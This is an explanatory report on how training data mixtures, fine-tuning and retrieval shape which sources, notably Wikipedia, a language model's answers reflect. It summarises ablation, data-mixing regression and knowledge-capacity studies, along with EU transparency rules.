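# How training data, fine-tuning and retrieval determine which sources a language model's answers reflect

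## How text gets from a source into an answer

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers train it by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let people chat with such a model, and many also search the web before they answer.

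When a chatbot states a fact, someone such as an encyclopedia editor, a reporter or a forum user has usually written it down first. Which writers the answer reflects depends on what text the developers trained the model on, how much weight they gave each source, what further training they applied, and which documents the chatbot fetches when someone asks a question. Wikipedia is a convenient source to follow through these stages because it is small and free to copy, developers have often given it extra weight, and chatbots that search the web also fetch and cite it.

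### One fact, three routes

Take one sentence from an encyclopedia article: Lake Baikal, in Siberia, has a maximum depth of 1,642 metres.

The sentence may enter during pretraining, the first and longest training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, either a word or part of a word. Given the sentence up to "a maximum depth of", the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program calculates how each weight would have to change to make the actual next token more likely, then adjusts all the weights very slightly in that direction. This is done to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Researchers often convert the average loss over a text into perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts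 the text better.

Training on a sentence once changes a model very little. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) gives the training settings for the OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. The 7-billion-weight model processed 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens at each step, so the Baikal sentence would share its step with about four million other tokens. A model is more likely to learn a fact if many pages repeat it, or if it trains on the same page several times. Its parametric knowledge is what it can then state from its weights alone, with no document in the prompt (the text it receives along with the question). Memorisation is the stronger case, in which the model can reproduce the training text word for word or nearly so. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in both cases the weights hold no pointer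 back to the article.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Fine-tuning, the second route, is any further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset. That dataset could include Baikal's depth in more encyclopedia text, an approach researchers call continued pretraining, or in a question paired with a good answer. Post-training is the developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an assistant. OLMo 2's post-training had three steps. The 7- and 13-billion-weight models first learned to imitate responses to about 939,000 prompts. They then trained on pairs of responses in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had rated one higher for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. Finally, they trained on tasks with checkable answers, mostly mathematics, where only a correct answer earned a reward.

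Post-training uses far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for Olmo 3, the institute's next model family, at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining. That much text can add only a limited number of new facts, but it is probably plenty to change the model's tone, its caution and which facts it mentions unprompted.

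The third route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents when somebody asks a question and adds them to the prompt. Typically, software turns the question into a search, ranks the results, extracts the most promising passages and places them beside the question. The model still predicts its answer token by token, but the prompt now includes "1,642 metres". Its weights don't change. A knowledge conflict occurs when the passage gives a different depth from the model's parametric knowledge, or when two passages disagree.

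*Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines the routes in one expression, P(y | x, E, M, T, θ). This is the probability of an answer y given the question x, any retrieved documents E, the model M, the training data T and the weights θ that training produced. The Baikal article can be in T, E or both.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports an early comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3, tested "closed-book" with no documents to consult, and a fine-tuned retrieval system. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the retrieval system got 44.5% right and GPT-3 got 29.9%. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 got 71.2% and the retrieval system got 68.0%. The two systems differed in much more than retrieval, so the gaps do not measure the value of retrieval itself. The TriviaQA result does show that a model using only its weights could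 already match a retrieval system on some kinds of general knowledge.

### Facts, stance, wording and citation

An answer can take four different things from a source:

- A fact: the answer gives Baikal's depth as 1,642 metres.
- A stance: a newspaper treats the closure of the paper mill on Baikal's shore as long overdue, and so does the answer.
- Wording: the answer repeats a sentence of the article, clause for clause.
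- A citation: the answer shows the reader a link to the article.

A source's facts, wording, citation and viewpoint can each reach an answer without the others. To make training data for Olmo 3, the Allen Institute had Qwen2.5, another developer's model, write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages (*Olmo 3*, 2025). A model trained on this data can learn Wikipedia's facts in Qwen's phrasing. A chatbot can attach a Wikipedia link to a figure it would have given anyway. An answer can also report a government's claim accurately, in the government's own words, while rejecting it.

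### What training corpora contain

A corpus is a body of training text. Most of a modern corpus comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. Developers add smaller collections of books, academic papers, computer code and encyclopedia articles. The crawl often includes news and forum posts, according to the datasheet for the Allen Institute's corpus in *Dolma* (2024), and it can also include state media.

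Some developers set separate quotas for these genres. The share of training tokens that comes from one source or dataset is called its mixing ratio. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that DeepMind reserved 2% of Gopher's training mix for Wikipedia and 3% for code, then divided the remainder into 60% web text, 30% books and 10% news. A much smaller research mix in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) has 11.9% Reddit, 8.8% news, 8.1% books and 6.0% Wikipedia.

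Wikipedia's share of training text has fallen a long way. Google's researchers trained BERT, an influential early language model, on 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books (*BERT*, 2018). Later developers added text from the web. The table also draws on *The Pile* (2021), a public corpus of 22 sources, and on *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which documents the training data for Meta's first LLaMA models source by source.

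| Model or corpus | Year | Wikipedia's share | Passes over Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | about 76% of words | – |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3% of the training mix | 3.4 |
| The Pile | 2021 | 1.53% of bytes | 3 |
| Gopher | 2021 | 2% of the training mix | 1 |
| LLaMA | 2023 | 4.5% of the training mix | 2.45 |
| OLMo 2 (7B), pretraining | 2025 | just under 0.1% of tokens | 1 |
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 2025 | 0.04% of tokens | about 0.7 |

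The units differ, and the last two rows include Wikibooks, a sister project, but the direction is clear enough. Wikipedia's contribution stayed at 3.7 billion tokens from the corpus that *OLMo* (2024) describes to OLMo 2's, while the main web component grew from 2.18 trillion tokens to 3.71 trillion.

These shares count only the text that developers added under Wikipedia's name. Johnson and Lescak (2022), who work for the foundation that runs Wikipedia, note in *Considerations for Multilingual Wikipedia Research* that Common Crawl contains Wikipedia pages too, so a labelled share can understate the total. They also note that editors increasingly fill the fact boxes beside articles from templates and databases, and that the programs that strip articles down to plain text differ in how they handle templates. If Baikal's depth appeared only in such a box, some corpora might contain the article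 without the number.

### Filtering, deduplication and repetition

Developers discard most of the web pages they crawl. The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Simple rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. The team then removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining documents. The team next looked for near-copies, such as one article on several sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. Finally, it cut long passages that recurred across pages. That left 9.7 billion documents, of which 3.15 billion contributed to the final training mix, about one in eighty of those crawled.

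Deduplication can make the source of a fact harder to trace. If a hundred sites carry the same paragraph about Baikal, the copy that remains may come from a site that republished it.

Quality filters involve more editorial judgement. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), OLMo 2's web text was the top 10% of a deduplicated crawl, as ranked by an automatic classifier. For Olmo 3, the team trained its classifier to prefer pages that resemble either posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply or chatbot-style exchanges from several collections. "Quality" in this sense is largely a matter of style, and a true but badly written page can be excluded. For Meta's LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded Common Crawl pages that did not resemble them. The remaining Common Crawl pages supplied 67% of LLaMA's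 training mix. Wikipedia's own text supplied only 4.5%, but its editors' choice of references also helped to determine which Common Crawl pages were included.

Developers can also train a model on the same text more than once. OpenAI's researchers sampled the datasets they considered better more often, accepting that the model might fit those texts a little too closely. GPT-3 was therefore trained on Wikipedia 3.4 times over, but on less than half of its filtered Common Crawl data. Repetition stops helping fairly soon. In one OLMo 2 experiment, a second copy of the mathematics data raised a score on school mathematics problems from 63.5 to 66.0, but with four copies the score was 65.0.

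Developers have also changed when a source appears in training. After pretraining, the OLMo 2 team ran a shorter stage, called mid-training, on more selective text. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 7.11% of the 50-billion-token mix for the smallest of the three main models, about 75 times their pretraining share. In a longer 300-billion-token mix, the team repeated them four times. The Olmo 3 team went further, reasoning that small sources may have little effect during pretraining and are better saved for later. Its pretraining mix holds only about two thirds of the available Wikipedia text. Questions and answers written from Wikipedia make up 3% of its mid-training mix, which the 0.04% figure does not include.

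### What is public about commercial models

Nearly all of these figures come from developers who chose to publish them. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that the major companies do not disclose where their flagship models' data comes from. Sometimes developers also withhold the total amount of data, so outsiders cannot work out a source's share. The OLMo 2 team could not estimate how much computing Mistral's models took to train because it did not know how many tokens they were trained on, and Qwen's developers declined to give exact counts for each model size.

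Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Providers use it to name the main public datasets, list the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, and report data sizes in broad ranges. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

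The Commission has had enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. It can now examine models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, but its questions were about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Even a complete summary could list Wikipedia among a company's sources without showing whether the model was trained on it once or ten times, or at which stage.

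### Influence and provenance

Suppose a chatbot gives Baikal's depth correctly and somebody asks where the number came from. That could be a question about influence: how much would the answer change if a given training document were absent? Or it could be about provenance: which documents contain or support what the answer says, whether or not they caused it? (Hohensinner and colleagues use "provenance" more broadly, for the record of where data came from and how people processed it.)

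The Wikipedia article is an excellent reference for the figure of 1,642 metres, but it may have almost no influence on the model's answer. So many other pages give the same figure that a model trained without the article would probably answer identically. Conversely, thousands of pages that never mention Baikal, and so couldn't serve as references, may have taught the model to answer a question about depth with a number and a unit. Without any of those pages, the model might not give a usable answer.

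The most direct test of a source's influence is ablation, which means retraining the model without one part of its training data, such as Wikipedia, and seeing what changes. This takes a lot of computing (pretraining accounted for over 90% of Olmo 3's), so researchers usually ablate small models. Gradient-based influence methods avoid retraining by using the direction in which a document pushed the model's weights to estimate how much it raised or lowered the probability of a particular answer.

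Text matching searches the training corpus for runs of words that also occur in the answer. It requires an open corpus, and it can trace content and wording to a source but cannot establish that the source caused the answer. Comparing answers requires no access to the corpus. Researchers put the same questions to different models, in different languages, or with and without a document in the prompt, and check whose facts or stance the answers resemble. If only the document differs, the change in the answer measures that document's effect, but if the models differ in many other ways, a resemblance to one newspaper may have many explanations. Citation counts tally the websites that chatbots link to. A source that shaped the model's weights during training will not appear in them unless the system also retrieves it.

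## Removing Wikipedia and other sources before training

The Pile, a public corpus of 22 sources, suits ablation because its text is labelled by source. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) grouped those sources into nine domains. They trained ten models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the whole corpus and nine with a different domain removed from each.

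Wikipedia was the second smallest domain, with about 2% of the text. Two domains held web pages: Common Crawl, and OpenWeb, which contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Five more held, respectively, books, biomedical papers from PubMed, other academic writing, legal documents, and code and mathematics. The last, Social, contained film subtitles, chat logs, emails and similar text.

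The team then fine-tuned every model on Natural Questions to teach it to answer questions, and tested it on 27 question sets. Eleven of these contain Wikipedia text, seven come at least partly from the web, and four are in both groups. The rest cover novels, biomedicine, school exams and common sense. The score, F1, gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the reference answer. The table shows each model's change in F1 relative to the model trained on everything.

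| Domain removed | Share of text | Wikipedia questions | Web questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 1% | −0.8 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 | −5.3 | −0.3 |
| Books | 7% | −3.5 | −6.3 | −2.7 |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −2.0 | −4.1 | −1.4 |
| Legal | 9% | −2.7 | −2.9 | −0.6 |
| Academic | 13% | −0.3 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| PubMed | 15% | −0.3 | −3.0 | −1.2 |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.5 | −3.1 | −0.1 |
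| Common Crawl | 27% | −3.2 | −6.2 | −4.8 |

Removing Wikipedia lowered the score on Wikipedia questions by only 1.3, less than the average loss of 1.6 across the nine removals. Removing Common Crawl or books lowered it far more, and removing court filings and patents lowered it twice as much as removing Wikipedia did.

The legal result is hard to explain by content and is probably noise. Longpre and colleagues trained each model once, so they could not separate the effect of the data from random variation between runs. They also measured every change against the same full-data model, so an unusually good run for that model would make all the removals look harmful. That may have happened with the web questions, where all nine removals lowered the score. It is safer to compare the removals with one another. By that comparison, the web questions are better evidence for Wikipedia's value than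 the Wikipedia questions, since removing Wikipedia, which was 2% of the text, caused the third-largest loss on the web questions.

Removing a specialised source sometimes lowered the score on its own subject. Removing PubMed cut the biomedical score by 5.8, more than any other removal. But removing the academic domain raised the score on academic questions by 2.2, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9.

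Removing Wikipedia also made toxic output more likely. The researchers had each model continue harmless openings 25 times each and used an automatic classifier to detect toxic continuations. Without Wikipedia, the probability of getting at least one rose from 45.4% to 49.4%, the highest of the ten models. Removing books or OpenWeb lowered it. These results also come from single runs, but they are consistent with Wikipedia containing much less profanity than books.

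### What is left after a removal

Deleting the Wikipedia domain from the Pile removes only one copy of Wikipedia. Common Crawl contains another, other sites republish whole articles, and journalists and students quote or paraphrase them. A travel page about Siberia may give Lake Baikal's depth because its writer looked it up on Wikipedia. The books and papers that Wikipedia's editors drew on may also be in the corpus. Longpre and colleagues suggest that this kind of overlap explains why removing the academic data had so little effect, since the web and book domains cover so many topics that plenty of academic information remains.

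Because the sources overlap, the effects of removing each one separately do not add up to their combined contribution. If Wikipedia and Common Crawl each mention Baikal's depth often enough for a model to learn it, removing either one alone would not stop the model from learning it, but removing both would.

All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the one without Wikipedia trained on slightly more of everything else. The ablation therefore measures how a score changes when a developer replaces the labelled Wikipedia collection with a little more of the other sources. This is useful to a developer deciding whether to license or collect a source, but it doesn't measure how many of a model's facts Wikipedia's editors wrote down.

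Many of the Wikipedia questions are also a poor test of stored facts. In SQuAD, which supplies two of the eleven sets, each question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and the model has to find the answer there. In *ANNA*, Jun, Jang and colleagues (2022) found that adding other training data to Wikipedia hardly changed scores on SQuAD's first version. A model pretrained on 12 GB of Wikipedia alone scored 90.99. Adding 580 GB of web text raised the score to 91.02, while adding books as well as a second web collection lowered it to 90.22. On this kind of test, leaving out the other sources changes scores about as little as leaving out Wikipedia.

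### Wikipedia, news or stories alone

Training a model on a single source prevents other sources from standing in for it. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a model of 125 million weights that learns by filling in hidden words, on about 12 GB of English Wikipedia, news or stories. They tested its factual knowledge with sentences that had a word missing, such as one describing Humphrey Cobb as a novelist and "screenwriter", with the second word hidden. An answer was correct only if the model ranked the right word above every other word in its vocabulary. Unlike SQuAD, which supplies a passage containing the answer, this tested knowledge stored in the model's weights.

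The choice of source affected factual knowledge more than grammar, common sense or reasoning. The model trained on Wikipedia learned facts faster than the one trained on news, and the one trained on stories learned them very slowly. The effect was much clearer than in the Pile ablation, as expected when a model has no other source for the facts. However, the facts in the test came from Wikipedia, and the news model might have done best on a test built from newspaper archives. The result is therefore good evidence that models learn the facts in the text they train on, but weak evidence that they learn more facts from Wikipedia than from news.

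A model trained on 4 GB of Wikipedia did almost as well as one trained on 12 GB, even on the factual test. Both trained for a million steps, or roughly 140 passes over the smaller corpus and 47 over the larger. Repetition may have made up for some of the missing text, but the model couldn't learn facts that appear only in the missing part. Perhaps most of the tested facts recur across Wikipedia, or the model was too small to hold many more. It may also have guessed correctly from patterns, such as by inferring a person's nationality from their name. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

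A 36 GB mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories gave the best results on every type of test. Because tripling the amount of Wikipedia had so little effect, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggested that variety might matter more than quantity. Longpre and colleagues later reached a similar view using the Pile.

### Replacing single removals with a regression

A removal tests a source at only two shares, its usual one and zero. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, varied all the shares at once. They trained 512 tiny models, each with a million weights, on random mixtures of 17 Pile sources. Each model trained on a billion tokens. They then fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mixing ratios. The simplest version is a weighted sum:

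y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ωₙxₙ

Here y is the loss on some chosen text, each x is one source's share of the training mix, and the ωs are numbers that the regression estimates from the runs.

In a made-up example, a researcher trains three small models on different mixtures of three sources and measures each model's loss on unseen encyclopedia text.

| Run | Web | Wikipedia | Books | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
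| A | 90% | 0% | 10% | 3.95 |
| B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 3.55 |
| C | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3.45 |

From A to B, Wikipedia replaces 20 percentage points of web text and the loss falls by 0.40, or 0.020 per point. From B to C, books replace another 20 points of web text and the loss falls by 0.10, or 0.005 per point. If k is the percentage of Wikipedia and b the percentage of books, the loss is y = 4.00 − 0.020k − 0.005b. The formula has no term for web text because web text makes up the rest of the data.

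The formula can now predict the loss for mixtures that nobody has trained on. For 60% web text, 10% Wikipedia and 30% books, it predicts a loss of 3.65. Removing Wikipedia raises the predicted loss to 3.85 if web text replaces it, but only to 3.80 if books do.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish between removing a document, giving it slightly more weight and changing the whole mixture. An estimate of the effect of one of these interventions is not an estimate of the effects of the others. For example, a source could be very valuable up to a certain share of the mixture and nearly worthless beyond it. If the source has already reached that share, a small increase would change little, while removing it would do a lot of harm.

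A weighted sum cannot represent that, because it gives every extra point of Wikipedia the same value. It also cannot represent overlap between sources, which should make Wikipedia worth less in a mixture that already has a lot of web text. Liu, Zheng and colleagues therefore also fitted a more flexible formula made of many small decision trees. They used both formulas to rank 64 new mixtures, then trained a model with a billion weights on each mixture to find the true order. The rank correlation with the true order, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation, was 0.88 for the weighted sum and 0.97 for the decision trees. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) uses the same 512 runs and adds terms for pairs of sources. These terms improved the predictions at all three model sizes tested, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped at the largest size.

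*RegMix* found that a model's skill at predicting Common Crawl text was a better guide to its performance on standard tests than its skill at predicting Wikipedia text. This was unexpected, because many of the tests derive from Wikipedia. Training on the Pile's Common Crawl portion alone gave an average score of 46.8, compared with 45.1 for the mixture that the Pile's creators chose by hand, which included extra passes over Wikipedia. The mixture chosen by *RegMix*'s regression scored 47.3. But many of these tests are about common sense or reading, so a developer who chose a mixture this way could cut Wikipedia's share, see the average score rise and not notice that the model had lost some less common facts.

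The method also works for individual websites. In another experiment, the team split FineWeb, a corpus of web pages, into 100 domains by web address, including en.wikipedia.org, and trained 1,000 tiny models on mixtures of these domains.

### Experiments on newer corpora

The 2025 and 2026 experiments described here support parts of this account, but none removes only Wikipedia from a large English corpus. The nearest equivalent is in Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan with far less text online than English. For *PashtoCorp* (2026), researchers briefly trained an existing multilingual model further on a new corpus, leaving out one group of sources at a time. Wikipedia supplied only 0.7% of the documents, but removing it cut the model's score at recognising names of people, places and organisations from about 20% to 10.3%. Removing web pages worsened general prediction the most,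 raising perplexity from 6.06 to 6.58.

This effect is much larger than the one Longpre and colleagues found in English. One plausible reason is that the Pashto web has fewer copies of Pashto Wikipedia. But the runs lasted only 400 steps. The paper's entity data also include WikiANN, a collection built from Wikipedia, so the test may have favoured Wikipedia, as the RoBERTa test did.

*It's All Training* (2026) compares models trained on single sources. One model of 600 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, with about 17 passes over 9 billion tokens. Another trained on educational PDFs, with 1.2 passes over 130 billion tokens. Neither could produce valid multiple-choice answers without some post-training. Even then, both scored at chance on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with 24.0% and 25.6% respectively. A third model, trained on synthetic text that included instructions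 and answer formats from the start, beat both by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Wikipedia evidently contains many of the facts that MMLU tests, so a model with a low score may have learned facts from its source without being able to use them.

Later evidence better supports the link between a source and the kinds of questions it helps with. *SmolLM2* (2025), which describes a small open model, compared two filtered web corpora by training on 350 billion tokens of each. The corpus filtered for educational pages led to better scores on academic tests, while the other, which had more varied and conversational text, led to better scores on tests of common sense. The developers chose a mixture of the two, which kept nearly all of the academic advantage.

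Web text no longer always matters most. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a corpus with a large amount of instruction, reasoning and mathematics text. Removing the web pages lowered the share of school mathematics problems the model solved from 47% to 41%, while removing the instruction and mathematics text lowered it to 3% and caused the largest fall in the average score. The Pile had nothing quite like this material, so Longpre and colleagues could not have measured its effect.

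Wikipedia's share of pretraining text has also fallen since the Pile, so removing it at that stage would probably have even less effect today. Removing Wikipedia-based text from mid-training would be a more informative test.

### Cost, noise and the size of the models

Retraining takes a lot of computation. Training a model is commonly estimated to take six arithmetic operations per weight per token. Each of the Pile models processed about 185 billion tokens, so each took roughly 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, and the set of ten took ten times that. In a smaller recent ablation for its Portuguese models, *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) trained four models of the same size on 46 billion tokens each, which together took about as much computation as one Pile model. Liu, Wang and colleagues needed about 15 days and 684 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each of their much smaller RoBERTa runs.

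Computing time grows quickly if researchers repeat runs to separate the effects of the data from chance. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models on 25 corpora, with three random seeds (different starting weights and orders of the data) for each combination of corpus and size. The corpora included versions of the Allen Institute's Dolma without Reddit or without code, but none without Wikipedia. The project took about 820,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 94 years on a single chip.

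Their repeated runs indicate roughly how uncertain the Pile results are. Among models with a billion weights that differed only in their random seed, accuracy on many tests had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points. If the F1 scores in the Pile study varied that much, researchers would need about 19 models trained with Wikipedia and 19 without to be reasonably sure of a 1.3-point difference. This estimate is pessimistic because averaging over eleven question sets should reduce the noise, but one model of each kind is clearly too few.

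Small models take little computing, so training can be repeated many times. The 512 *RegMix* models together took about 2% of the computing needed for one model with a billion weights. The method assumes "rank invariance", meaning that a mixture that beats another in a small model will also beat it in a large one. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) contrasts this assumption with methods that let the best mixture change with model size.

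The evidence for rank invariance is mixed. Magnusson and colleagues found that results from models of 150 million weights correctly predicted which of two corpora would be better for a billion-weight model about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also saw one corpus overtake another as models grew. *Olmix* (2026) reports that the rank correlation with billion-weight models was only 0.73 for models of a million weights, the size used in *RegMix*, but over 0.89 for models of 15 million weights and above. However, *RegMix* predicted loss on a single body of web text, while *Olmix* averaged over many tasks. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best mixture changes with scale, and that a mixture adjusted for this beat the one that was best for a small model.

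All of these comparisons used models far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. They also mostly measured average scores, whereas a source's facts may have no visible effect until the model is large enough, or the source's share of the training data high enough, for the model to learn them. Longpre and colleagues found a data effect that was much weaker in small models. They trained models on web text collected up to different years and tested them on tasks from various years. Each year of mismatch lowered the score by 0.41 on average for models with 1.5 billion weights, but by only 0.08 for models with 20 million. Testing only the smaller models would have suggested that the age of the training text hardly mattered.

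## How large a source's share must be before its facts are learned

Removing a source has no effect on a model that learned nothing from it, however good the source's facts are. Whether a model learns from a small source depends partly on how much the model can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models only on biographies of invented people. Details such as birth dates and employers were drawn at random from fixed lists, so the models could not guess them and the researchers could calculate how many bits of information the biographies contained. (One bit settles a choice between two equally likely answers.) After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about two bits per weight, so a model twice as large could hold twice as much. After 100 exposures, they stored about one. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites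 a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight.

At two bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. But developers train models on more than facts, and Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed similar biographies with web text and found that the linear law no longer held. Some models learned almost none of the facts, even though they had ample capacity to store them.

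### Invented people in real web text

Each invented person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study and an employer. Gracie Tessa Howell, for example, was born in St. Louis. A program picked each detail at random and wrote a sentence about it, choosing from five phrasings and shuffling the sentences every time. Web text contains nothing about these people, so the researchers controlled exactly how often each fact appeared.

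The web text came mostly from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. The models followed the design of Pythia, an openly published model family, and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Most of the main runs used 32 billion tokens. The biographies contained so little text that training repeated them many times, about 100 times for a set of 320,000 at a mixing ratio of 10%. To test recall, the researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match. Random guessing would score 0.44%.

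The table shows the 70M model's average accuracy over three runs on 320,000 biographies.

| Biographies' share of training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The standard deviation between runs was at most 3.1 points, so chance cannot explain the pattern. The accuracy of a 410M model trained on 1.28 million biographies rose even more abruptly, from near zero at a ratio of 30% to about 80% at 40%. When the ratio was fixed and model size varied, accuracy similarly stayed near zero up to a certain size and then climbed quickly above 60%. Gu and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions, a physics term for changes such as freezing.

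A jump also appeared in models with 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. But these were trained on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, with 20,000 and 10,000 biographies, so the result is weaker evidence about fully trained large models.

To test whether a low ratio only slows learning, the researchers kept the ratio at 20% and trained the 70M model for 16 times as long. It still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. The model had enough capacity, since by the linear law it could hold about 140 million bits, and the biographies contained roughly 15 million, not counting the names. Above a ratio of 40%, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was inversely proportional to the ratio, as it would be if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 40%, it rose much faster as the ratio fell, and at 25% the model needed more than twice as much training as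 even an exponential curve predicted.

### Why a model can miss a small source entirely

Gu and colleagues explain this by treating a fully trained model as the best model that can store M bits. Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, so the best model uses each bit where it lowers that average most.

Consider the source of facts alone. Suppose that each fact comes up with the same frequency p, so that a fraction p of the source's tokens depend on it. If a model lacks a 10-bit fact, it loses 10 bits on each of those tokens. Storing one bit of the fact saves one bit on a fraction p of the tokens, which lowers the average loss by p. Every stored bit has this same value until the model holds all H bits of the facts:

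loss on the source = C + p × (H − M), for M up to H

Here C is the loss that remains when the model knows every fact. The formula matches Allen-Zhu and Li's result because stored knowledge grows linearly with capacity.

Web text has diminishing returns. A model's first bits go to grammar and common words, which lower the loss a great deal, and later bits go to rarer patterns. Experiments have repeatedly found that the loss follows a power law in model size:

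loss on web text = C′ + A × M^(−α)

C′ is again the loss that remains however large the capacity, and A and α are positive constants. By differentiation, one more bit of capacity lowers the web loss by αA × M^(−α−1).

Now combine the two, with the source making up a share r of the tokens and web text the rest. A bit used for facts lowers the overall loss by r × p. A bit used for web text lowers it by (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1). The best model therefore contains none of the facts unless

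r × p > (1 − r) × αA × M^(−α−1)

When r is small, 1 − r is close to 1, and the critical ratio is approximately

r = αA / (p × M^(α+1))

The critical ratio follows a power law in model size because the value of an extra bit of capacity for web text also follows one. The number of training steps does not appear in the formula because longer training gives a model more exposure both to each fact and to everything that competes with it. All the facts have the same frequency, so they become worth storing at nearly the same point, which produces the jump.

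In a made-up example, a source contains a million facts of 10 bits each, and each fact comes up once per 10 million tokens of the source. The source makes up 1% of the training data, and α is 0.25. The large model has 16 times the capacity of the small one. The middle two rows of the table give reductions in overall loss, in billionths of a bit per token.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
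| Capacity | 200 million bits | 3.2 billion bits |
| Value of one more bit for web text | about 4 | about 0.12 |
| Value of one bit for the source's facts | 1 | 1 |
| Critical mixing ratio | about 4% | about 0.12% |

The facts would fill only 5% of the small model, yet the best small model contains none of them, because every bit is more useful for web text. The large model has already gained most of what it can from web text. An extra bit used for web text is 32 times less useful there than in the small model (16 to the power 1.25), so the best large model contains all the facts.

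To test the power law, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared with different frequencies and together made up 1% of the training data. For each model size, they found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as models grew, with an exponent of 1.152. The theory, which leaves out the training process, came close, predicting 1.283 from how quickly the loss on web text fell. A model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer according to the experiment, or 19 times rarer according to the theory.

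In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted examples of two artificial tasks, one of them a form of addition, into ordinary training text at controlled frequencies, and trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In small models, updates from ordinary text undid what the model had learned from one batch of rare examples before the next batch arrived. Larger models retained more between batches and could build on it. The study tested tasks rather than facts, but the same process could explain why 3,000 exposures to a biography had almost no lasting effect.

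Extra training does help if the other text contains nothing worth learning. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture in which one eighth of the text was useful biographies and the rest described 100 million other invented people, most of whom never appeared. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge than they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. This probably differs from Gu and colleagues' result because random biographies seen less than once on average take up training time but offer no lasting reduction in loss, so they don't compete for capacity as web text does.

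### The test on Wikipedia facts

Gu and colleagues also tested published models on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions made from the Wikidata database. Each question comes with the monthly page views of the related Wikipedia article. They used these views as a rough guide to how often a fact appears on the web, because mentions are hard to count in such large training sets. For each model in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, they found the popularity above which it answered 60% of questions correctly. This threshold fell as models grew, roughly following a power law whose slope differed between families.

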